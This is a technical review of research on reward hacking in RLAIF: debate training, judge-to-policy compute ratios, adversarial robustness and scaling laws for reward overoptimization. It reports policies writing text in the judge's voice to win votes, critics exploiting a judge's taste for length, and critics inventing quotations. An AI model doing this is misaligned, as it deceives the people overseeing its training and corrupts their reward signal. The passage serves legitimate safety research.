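More verdicts and critiques from the same judge still depend on what that judge can notice. A critic can point out an error that the judge would miss on every reading. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style math problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that accuracy but soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

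In the baseline runs, the judge saw only the problem and the policy's solution. The policy learned to exploit the judge despite the eight votes. Reward kept rising while the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers fell steadily. Accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy had begun to write passages in the voice of the judge or of an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

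Text that impersonates the judge is present in the input for all eight votes, so averaging them can't remove its effect. The study had no matching runs with one vote, so it doesn't show how much using eight helped.

In the debate runs, the same policy also played the critic, and the rewards from both roles updated its weights. The critic read a solution and wrote a short critique, and the judge read both before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers also trained one policy directly on the true answers, to show what a perfect judge might achieve.

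| Source of reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more to a developer who has no true answers and can't tell when to stop. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that it is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. The two-point difference is also less certain because it comes from only three and four runs.

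The debate runs also put less pressure on the judge at each step. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and about half of each batch trained the solver. If the size of an update is proportional to both, the solver's training moved the weights about an eighth as far per step as in the baseline. That would delay exploitation even if the critic were useless. Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the debate policies passed the baseline's peak accuracy and then stayed there. But the three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so they don't isolate the effect of the lower learning rate.

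A critic also puts pressure on the judge. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this, although the critic still occasionally dominated at 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict it. A drawback of the limits is that some errors are hard to explain in 100 words.

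Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of the problems.

A critic's knowledge helps only if the judge acts on it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic with true labels. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict.

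Two other changes to the setup failed to help. In preliminary runs with frozen critics, the policy did no better than in the baseline, so the critic apparently has to train alongside the solver. The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The policy exploited this version faster than it exploited a baseline with the same number of judgments, because the judge's preference depended partly on things other than correctness.

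*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics in five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, using programming and logic puzzles and without training any of the models. In three pairings, the critic substantially improved the judge's verdicts and cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it had no measurable effect. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a critique can't be counted as a fixed amount of scrutiny.

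### Trading the judge's reasoning for a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy exploited the weakened judge faster than the standard one. A critique slowed the exploitation, and adding a rebuttal, in which the solver replies to the critic before the judge votes, slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as the standard judge did with a critique alone. The weakened judge's agreement with the true answers started lower but declined at a similar rate.

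In this experiment, one rebuttal roughly made up for the loss of the judge's own reasoning. This is the closest result to a measured exchange rate, but it compares two kinds of scrutiny, so it doesn't show how to convert between scrutiny and optimization pressure. The experiment also compared accuracy and the judge's decline, and did not use a threshold to measure when that decline began.

This result gives only one point on what is probably a curve. Adding a rebuttal gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge, so the value of a turn depends on the judge. The results also don't show whether a second rebuttal would compensate for a still weaker judge.

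Optimization pressure may also have differed between the two sides of the comparison. Training picks one turn at random for each prompt and updates the policy only on that turn. About half the prompts therefore train the original solution when there is a critique, and only about a third do when there is also a rebuttal. The policy may have learned to exploit the judge more slowly in the runs with a rebuttal simply because it had less practice at writing solutions.

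The amount of scrutiny in a turn also changes during a run. The same policy writes the solutions and the critiques, so the critic can improve as the solver does. This could be why debate holds up over long training, since scrutiny grows along with pressure. But a turn late in training isn't the same unit as a turn at the start, and a developer can't know in advance how much scrutiny it will provide.

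Careful argument was not the main reason the extra turns helped. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in their untrained debates, where a single critique gave nearly all of the improvement. Training or the judge's weakness could explain the difference, but neither study varied both.

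## Comparing the two sides in compute

Compute can measure both optimization pressure and scrutiny, whereas reasoning tokens, verdicts and debate turns measure only scrutiny. The policy and the judge run on the same kind of chip, and every token that either model processes takes a predictable amount of arithmetic. A developer could therefore add up the arithmetic on each side and divide one total by the other.

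The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. A language model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs for each token it reads or writes, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOPs: 2N to run the model forward and 4N to work out how each parameter should change. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for a given token. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies both estimates to reinforcement learning.

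In GRPO, generating a rollout takes 2N per token and training on it takes 6N, for a total of 8N. If there is a KL penalty, a frozen reference model also processes every token, which brings the total to 10N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses these totals. Sudalairaj and colleagues use them too, but raise the figure to 12N in their own calculations as a cautious upper bound that allows for overhead.

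### The judge-to-policy compute ratio

The judge-to-policy compute ratio, R, is the judge's FLOPs divided by the policy's over the same rollouts. Suppose the policy has N_π parameters and writes answers of a tokens. The judge has N_J parameters, writes r tokens of reasoning, and gives m verdicts per answer. Without a KL penalty,

R = 2mN_J(a + r) / (8N_π·a) = (m/4)·(N_J/N_π)·(1 + r/a).

In this example, the policy and the judge have 8 billion parameters each, and answers are 2,000 tokens long, close to the 2,048-token limit in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Each answer gets one verdict, every rollout is used for an update, and there is no KL penalty. The calculation ignores the prompt and the judge's instructions. The policy then uses 8 × (8 × 10⁹) × 2,000 = 1.28 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per answer. The low-effort judge, which wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, uses 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, for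 a judge-to-policy ratio of 0.26. The high-effort judge wrote 982 tokens and uses 4.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs, for a ratio of 0.37.

A 23-fold increase in reasoning raises the judge's compute only 1.46-fold, because most of that compute goes into reading the answer. A judge of this size that wrote no reasoning would still have a ratio of 0.25. Yet the policies severely exploited the low-effort judge, whereas gold reward kept rising with the high-effort one. With 500-token answers, the ratio would rise more between the low-effort and high-effort judges, from 0.27 to 0.74.

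The table applies the same assumptions to more of Liu and colleagues' judges. It assumes that the 4-billion-parameter judge also wrote 982 tokens. As before, "no" means only that gold reward kept rising.

| Judge, with an 8-billion-parameter policy | R | Severe exploitation, according to gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, high effort | 0.19 | no |
| 8 billion, low effort | 0.26 | yes |
| 8 billion, high effort | 0.37 | no |
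| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.44 | yes |
| 8 billion, no reasoning, comparing pairs | 1.75 | yes |

No threshold on R separates the judges that failed from those that held up. The judge with the smallest ratio held up, and the one with the largest failed. Even if the 4-billion-parameter judge always wrote its maximum of 4,096 tokens, its ratio would be 0.38, still below that of the 14-billion-parameter judge.

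The ratio also leaves out the compute used to train the judge. Liu and colleagues used eight GPUs to train their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's traces. Each pass through the data took about ten hours, and the judges needed two or three passes, for a total of about 160 to 240 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the traces. This is far less than the 3,840 GPU-hours it took to host a judge for a full policy run. Policies exploited the judges that had skipped this training, however much those judges reasoned during the run.

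Changing the policy's size instead of the judge's also tests the ratio R. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same judge. The largest policy used 4.6 times as much compute per token as the smallest, so R fell by the same factor if answers were equally long. The incorrect-credit rate still rose by about 25 points at every size.

A more basic problem is that R stays constant during a run if the lengths of answers and reasoning don't change, because every rollout adds to both sides in the same proportion. R therefore can't indicate when exploitation will begin. A developer could instead divide the policy's total compute so far by the judge's compute on one answer. That ratio grows during training, but it is the rollout count multiplied by a constant, so it has the same weaknesses as the count.

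### Tokens, hardware, time and cost

Other measures of compute give very different ratios from FLOPs for the same run. The table compares the low-effort and high-effort judges from the worked example. The last row assumes that Liu and colleagues used their default hardware for both judges.

| Judge's total divided by policy's total | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 0.02 | 0.49 |
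| FLOPs, with 8N per policy token | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| FLOPs, with 12N per policy token | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPUs reserved | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting only the tokens each model writes preserves the 23-fold difference between the judges, while counting GPUs removes it. In the two FLOP rows, the choice of accounting method matters about as much as the judge's effort, since the high-effort judge at 12N has almost the same ratio as the low-effort judge at 8N.

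Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the policy and 32 for the judge, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. A judge can need as many GPUs as the policy, despite using far fewer FLOPs, partly because writing is slow. A model can read 2,000 tokens in parallel, but it has to write 982 tokens one at a time, fetching its weights from memory for each one. GPUs reserved for one stage may also sit idle while another stage finishes.

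*Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) treats the division of GPUs among writing rollouts, judging them and updating the policy as a separate problem. The amount of work each GPU completes depends on how developers deploy these three stages. One test case pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts judge that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. The judge uses less than half as many FLOPs per token as the policy but needs memory for about four times as many weights.

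Pairwise judging can increase training time much more than total FLOPs. With eight rollouts per prompt, a judge that scores each answer separately makes eight calls, while one that compares every pair once makes 28 and reads two answers in each. With the lengths in the worked example, the high-effort judge's FLOPs would rise 5.8-fold, but the total for policy and judge together would rise only 2.3-fold. Liu and colleagues report that training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, which would make sense if waiting for the judge took up most of the run.

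Repeated verdicts raise a similar difficulty. If a judge votes eight times on each answer, the formula multiplies its compute by eight, but software can often store the result of reading the answer and reuse it for every vote. Eight votes from the high-effort judge then give a ratio of 1.2 instead of 3.0.

Cost also depends on token prices. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question 200 times and check every answer 50 times. At about 13,000 tokens per check, a question from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, would take 130 million tokens and cost about $650. Discarding weak answers after ten checks would reduce the cost to $200. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker would then cut it by about 94%, to $12, without reducing the number of checks. Flash was a somewhat less effective checker, though. With Flash,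 the system solved 119 of 200 problems on another mathematics benchmark, compared with 135 when Pro checked its own answers.

Researchers also disagree on which tokens to count for the policy. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and an answer has 500. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts only the answer when the policy generates it, but counts the prompt and the answer when the policy is trained, which gives 16,000N FLOPs. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts both each time and gets 20,000N. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* describes its figures as normalized estimates rather than hardware measurements.

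The difference can be much larger for agents, which act over many turns. Under the standard estimates, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the policy's compute and training on them takes the rest. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation took 89% and training only 11%. Its totals include every token the agent read while acting, but leave out training on groups in which all the rollouts earned the same reward. The standard estimates imply that the agent processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on. A ratio from such a run isn't comparable with one calculated at 8N per token.

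### Dividing compute between answers and checks

Several studies vary both sides at once, mostly without training the policy. In Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, one model wrote S answers to each mathematics problem, and the same model, usually after fine-tuning as a verifier, checked each answer V times. The answer with the highest average verdict won. If a check is λ times as long as an answer, the compute is proportional to

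C = S(1 + λV).

This formula counts only the tokens the model writes, so it leaves out the compute used to read answers, which made up most of the total in the worked example. The researchers set λ at 2 for the fine-tuned verifiers and 1 for the others. With 32 checks per answer and λ = 2, checking takes 64 times as much compute as writing the answers, a far higher ratio than in any of the training runs above.

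For each budget, Singhi and colleagues found the combination of S and V with the highest accuracy and fitted power laws to the results. Dividing the two exponents gives the last column.

| Model | Best number of answers | Best number of checks per answer | Extra checks per answer when answers double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | C^0.57 | C^0.39 | 61% |
| Qwen 7B | C^0.75 | C^0.32 | 34% |
| Llama 70B | C^0.69 | C^0.43 | 54% |

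These results give an exchange rate between optimization pressure and judge scrutiny, since S is the n of best-of-n and V is the number of verdicts. It is the rate that maximizes accuracy for a given compute budget, not the rate that keeps the onset of exploitation fixed, and it varies between models. A fine-tuned verifier matched the accuracy of an untrained one with up to 16 times less total compute, even though the researchers counted each of its checks as twice as long.

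Checking was often a poor use of a small compute budget. With Llama 8B, choosing the most common answer worked better until checking had eight times as much compute. Checking needed 128 times as much compute as that method to beat its best result by 3.8%. Singhi and colleagues measured only accuracy at selection and left the same comparison under a fixed time limit to future work.

Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy at selection, varying the number of answers up to 200 and the number of checks up to 50. They found the largest gains when both increased. With the number of checks fixed, accuracy still rose with the number of answers, even on only those questions for which at least one answer was correct. They ran this test because they expected more answers to make the checker's task harder, since it would have more wrong answers to reject. They attribute the rise to larger pools being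 more likely to contain a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to check.

On one AIME problem, only one of 200 answers was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong number. The checker scored the correct answer at 98%, the highest-scoring wrong answer at 76% and the most common answer at 36%. More pressure therefore doesn't always require more scrutiny per answer. But best-of-200 adds at most 4.3 nats of pressure, and the model couldn't learn from the checker's mistakes. A policy trained against the checker would produce more of the answers that the checker overrates, and clear writing might then help wrong answers score well.

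*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) extends this accounting to training by dividing a fixed FLOP budget for GRPO among writing rollouts, updating the policy and running the reward model. The best division depended on the policy's size, the budget, the reward system and the evaluation. Judging took almost no compute with rule-based rewards, but a noticeable share with a reward model that scores individual steps. The paper recommends that researchers report this division along with the total. It compares how well the trained policies perform, but not when they begin to exploit their rewards.

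Judging can take a large share of the compute without each answer getting close scrutiny. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small policy learns to suggest concepts that help a larger, frozen model solve problems. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the frozen model writes 1,024 answers and a judge checks each once. Nearly all the compute goes into estimating the reward, which makes the average reward more reliable but doesn't make the judge any harder to fool.

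### Attackers and defenders

Research on attacks is closer to the problem of exploitation, because an attacker deliberately searches for a model's errors. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models succeeded as they varied the attacker's resources and the model's reasoning compute. On many tasks with unambiguous rules, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Where the rules left room for interpretation, attackers kept finding loopholes even when the model reasoned for longer, and a judge with an incomplete rubric has a similar weakness.

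These experiments don't give a single exchange rate between attacker and defender compute because the defender's effort was always reasoning compute, while the attacker's was input length in some experiments and the number of attempts or optimization steps in others. The models were also fixed, so the results show how often attacks succeed, not how a policy changes in training.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models, raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest, a gain of roughly 5 percentage points per doubling. Its success rate at protecting a secret rose from about 60% to 80%, less than 3 points per doubling. The models' refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed. When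 the researchers assumed that attackers could read the reasoning as well as the final answer, more reasoning made the models less secure.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for instance because its training included similar attacks. The same number of FLOPs can therefore provide very different amounts of protection. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning helped judges trained on the gold judge's traces much more than judges trained without them.

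Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, plotted attack compute against defence compute. They trained classifiers, such as spam filters, to resist attacks, and measured how much compute an attacker then needed to succeed 2% of the time. On logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defence compute also doubles the attack compute needed, keeping their ratio constant. The slope was below 1 for every model size they plotted, so an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing compute by a smaller factor than the defender. If P\*(S) behaved the same way, doubling the judge's compute would less than double the pressure a developer could safely apply.

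Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. But the attacker started over on each example, whereas a policy carries what it has learned from one answer to the next. The defender also used its compute for training rather than for examining each input longer. So the slope can't be used as a conversion rate for judges.

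Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data to find how much defence training a model needs to keep attack success below 10%. The required compute grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model twice as large needed about 52% more. Canale searched for but found no studies, on reward hacking or any other risk, that directly measure how the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target grows with a model's capability.

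## Comparing the two sides in nats of information

FLOPs measure how much computation a judge does, but not how much information its score carries about an answer's quality. Mutual information measures this as the amount by which knowing the judge's score reduces uncertainty about the gold reward. It can be expressed in nats, as can KL divergence, the measure of optimization pressure. A developer could therefore ask how many nats of optimization pressure each nat of the judge's information supports.

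### The share of pressure that reaches gold reward

In the simplest model, proxy and gold reward are jointly normal across the starting policy's answers. Let P and G be the two rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z is noise unrelated to P. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, apply this model to best-of-n. The judge sees only P, so picking the highest P leaves the average of Z at zero. The chosen answer's expected gold reward is ρ times its expected proxy reward. A judge with ρ = 0.5 therefore earns half of what a perfect judge would earn from the same answers. In a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting, it earned 50.2% at n = 4,096.

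Shifting a normal distribution upward by d standard deviations takes d²/2 nats, and no other way of raising its average by d takes fewer. K nats can therefore raise proxy reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, and best-of-n approaches this limit when n is large. Gold reward then rises by ρ√(2K), the gain a perfect judge would get from ρ²K nats. With ρ = 0.5, a quarter of the pressure is useful, and the rest only selects for judge errors that favour the answer.

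In this model, the mutual information between one score and the gold reward is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which links the judge's information to the useful share of pressure.

| Correlation ρ | Information per score (nats) | Useful share of pressure | Gold gain from 8 nats (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 9% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 64% | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 81% | 3.6 |
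| 1 | no limit | 100% | 4.0 |

With a judge at ρ = 0.8 instead of 0.5, a developer could reach the same gold reward with 39% of the pressure. The saving in samples is harder to state because the simple formula holds only for very large n. Under that formula, a judge with correlation ρ needs n^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect judge with n. For ρ = 0.5 and n = 10, it gives 10,000 answers, but an exact calculation gives about 570. Reddy and Karmakar found that the formula overestimated the requirement by a factor of up to 24 in their tests.

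In this model, gold reward is ρ√(2K), which keeps rising with K for any positive ρ. If onset means the peak of gold reward, the model therefore has no onset, and even a judge with ρ = 0.1 could withstand unlimited pressure. The gap between proxy and gold reward, (1 − ρ)√(2K), grows from the start. It reaches one standard deviation at 2 nats when ρ = 0.5 and at 12.5 nats when ρ = 0.8. But a threshold on this gap depends on how the developer scales the scores, because multiplying every proxy score by ρ would remove the gap without changing which answer wins.

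The correlation also predicts poorly when rewards aren't normal. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's programming tests, a judge with ρ of about 0.50 earned only 32% of a perfect judge's gain at n = 4,096. Real language-model judges with ρ of about 0.12 earned 74% at n = 32, because they ranked the top answers well. Best-of-n uses only the judge's ranking, so the researchers replaced the ordinary correlation with one estimated from ranks. Their predictions for the real judges had a median error of about 4%, while predictions from the ordinary correlation were off by 79 percentage points.

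### What makes gold reward fall

Gold reward can fall even with normal scores if wrong answers' scores vary more than correct answers' scores do. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give the two groups separate score distributions. Correct answers have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong ones have μw and σw. In a large batch, the best correct score is roughly μc + σc√(2 log n), and the best wrong score follows the same formula with μw and σw. If μc is higher but σw is larger, correct answers win in small batches and wrong ones in large batches. The best wrong score catches up at

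log n\* = (μc − μw)² / [2(σw − σc)²].

Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1 for large n, this formula estimates onset in nats from the judge's scores alone. Suppose the means are 1 apart and σc = 1. If σw = 1.25, log n\* is 8 and n\* is about 3,000. If σw = 1.5, log n\* is only 2 and n\* is about 7. A random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 73% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. A fixed test of pairwise accuracy would therefore hardly distinguish the two judges, even though their safe pressure, measured by log n\*, differs by a factor of four.

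Yano and colleagues caution that n\* is an approximate crossing point, not the exact peak of accuracy. For example, the formula leaves out the share of answers that are correct. It also requires separate score distributions for correct and wrong answers, which a developer without labels doesn't have. They therefore fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores and treat the group with the higher mean as correct. That assumption would fail if a common exploit already outscored most correct answers.

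Rare but extreme errors can make a KL limit useless. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

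Suppose the chance that the judge overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. A policy could raise the frequency of errors above 100 points from one in a million answers to one in a hundred. This adds at least about one point to the average proxy reward and takes 0.08 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above 10,000 points to one in ten thousand answers adds at least as much but takes only 0.002 nats. True reward need not improve in either case. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on how the training is done.

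Kwa and colleagues also study selection that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. If the judge's error is independent of true reward and has a much heavier tail, a moderate threshold raises the average true reward, but the average falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises further. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

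They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but its scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for text that this model overrated found nothing extreme. A policy that gave the search's best text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model but gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

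Gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the judges' errors depended on true quality. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and it scores all other answers exactly. A score of 6 or more could come from an answer whose true quality is that high, which happens about once in a billion answers, or from a mediocre answer with a large error, which happens about once in a thousand. Nearly all top scores therefore go to mediocre answers. Raising the selection threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average true quality of the chosen answers from about 0.7 to 0.3. A much higher threshold raises the average again, but never above 1, even though no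 error is heavy-tailed.

A judge with no random error can still make the chosen answer worse as samples are added if its target is wrong. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a model in which each answer is a number and the judge prefers numbers close to its own target. Suppose the policy's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the right answer is 1, and the judge's target is 2. The expected squared error is 2 with one sample. It falls to a little under 0.5 with five or six samples, as the chosen answer moves toward 1, then rises toward 1 as the chosen answer approaches 2. If the judge's target were 1, more samples would always reduce the error, which would eventually shrink as 1/n² with n samples.

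The full model also varies a temperature, which controls how strongly selection favours the highest scores. When the judge's target is far enough from the truth, there is a finite best number of samples and, for a given number of samples, a best temperature. Halder and Pehlevan found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school math problems and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judged the answers. Giving the judge a more detailed prompt lowered the best temperature but left the best number of samples about the same. A more accurate judge may therefore allow stricter selection without allowing more samples. Halder and Pehlevan describe these experiments as qualitative support for their model.

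### How much pressure a judge's training data supports

The onsets in these models depend on where the judge's errors lie, which a total in nats doesn't show. An easier question to answer is how much improvement a judge's training data can support. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of this data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive and test one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

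Their model has a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The judge's training data consists of M comparisons, each recording which of two answers has the higher gold reward. The starting policy chooses answers without any information about their rewards. The expected gold gain of any policy within K nats of it is then at most

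σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two parts, one for pressure and one for data. For pressure, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, by a standard inequality. The smallest value of this expression is σ√(2K), which is the gain a perfect judge would produce.

A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of any other answer is the average. A policy therefore can't expect to do better than the best of about 2pM random draws, whose expected reward is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average.

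Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. If the M comparisons cover every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, they determine the set's full ranking. A policy can then draw up to about e^K of the relevant answers and choose the highest-ranked. For large K and M, its gain is about σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The same form holds for noisy comparisons, although more noise can lower the guaranteed gain.

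The researchers conclude that K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K leaves some possible gain unused, and a larger one risks exploitation without raising the limit. The table shows the case p = 1. Its last two columns use the exact expressions from the upper limit and from the ranking method.

| Comparisons M | log M (nats) | Upper limit (nats) | Ranking method (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
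| 600 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 6,000 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Under the log M rule, 600 comparisons support about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6. Each additional nat takes 2.7 times as much data under this rule and 7.4 times as much with the ranking method. If only a tenth of the answers are relevant to a prompt, the log M rule gives 2.3 fewer nats in every row.

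This is a conversion rate between pressure and training data, but K/M isn't constant, since 500 times the data supports only about twice the pressure. If the rule held exactly, K/log(pM) would be constant. The largest possible gain grows even more slowly than the pressure, because it depends on the pressure's square root. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise that gain by only about 40%.

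To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold judge compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers then trained smaller judges, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each judge, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain at any n up to 8,192.

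They fitted four curves to these peak gains. The table gives each curve's approximate range of R² (the share of variation the curve explains) across the judge sizes, selection methods and noise settings they tried.

| Curve | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.95–0.99 |
| log M | 0.95–0.99 |
| √M | 0.72–0.80 |
| M | 0.48–0.57 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over the two faster curves. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. For the smallest judge with exact labels, √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fitted that judge slightly better. For the two larger judges with exact labels, √(log M) had a statistically significant advantage. Each fit used ten judges.

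The gold rewards weren't exactly normal, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions aren't exactly met. But the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the judge with 600 comparisons had data from only two prompts. Some of the growth with M may therefore come from a wider range of topics.

Neither the theory nor the experiment shows at what pressure exploitation begins. The upper limit stops rising once K passes log(1 + 2pM), but it doesn't fall. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the judge scores each answer by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Proxy and gold gains are then equal on average at any pressure, so there is no exploitation. A real reward model doesn't meet this ideal, and the law doesn't give the pressure at which the model's errors begin to lower gold reward. The experiment also stopped at n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats, so it couldn't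 test whether 300,000 comparisons support 12.6 nats.

The researchers didn't train a policy either. They tried a second selection method, which gives each of the 8,192 sampled answers a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy reward. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The law fitted about as well with this method, but like best-of-n, it only chooses among answers the starting policy already gives.

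The conversion also applies only to a judge's training data, not to its effort on each answer. M stays the same if the judge reasons for longer or votes eight times, even when its verdicts improve. The information per score in the normal model is closer to judge scrutiny, but that model has no peak in gold reward. Unreliable scores also limit what more computation can achieve. Huang and colleagues prove that any selection method, however many answers it samples, in some cases falls short of a good comparison policy by at least ¼√(C·ε²), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient and ε² is the judge's mean squared error.

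### When comparisons carry little information

The number of comparisons can greatly overstate what a judge has learned from them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models human raters with limited attention. The log-odds that a rater prefers one answer are η + βΔ, where Δ is the true difference in reward, β is the rater's attention to it, and η is any bias toward one answer, such as a preference for its format. When the signal is weak, the information in a label grows with β².

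Suppose a rater without such a bias picks the better of two answers 55% of the time. Each label then carries about 0.007 bits about which answer is better, out of a possible one bit. If attention halves, the rater is right 52.5% of the time and each label carries a quarter as much information, so a developer would need four times as many labels to learn the same amount. Simply dividing M by four in the log M rule lowers the supported pressure by 1.4 nats.

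Uneven attention is worse, because extra labels don't correct the error it causes. Xing constructs an example with three answers in which raters prefer the better answer in every pair, but pay much more attention to some differences than to others. A standard reward model fitted to their choices ranks the second-best answer above the best, even with unlimited data. Measuring scrutiny by the number of comparisons would therefore be misleading.

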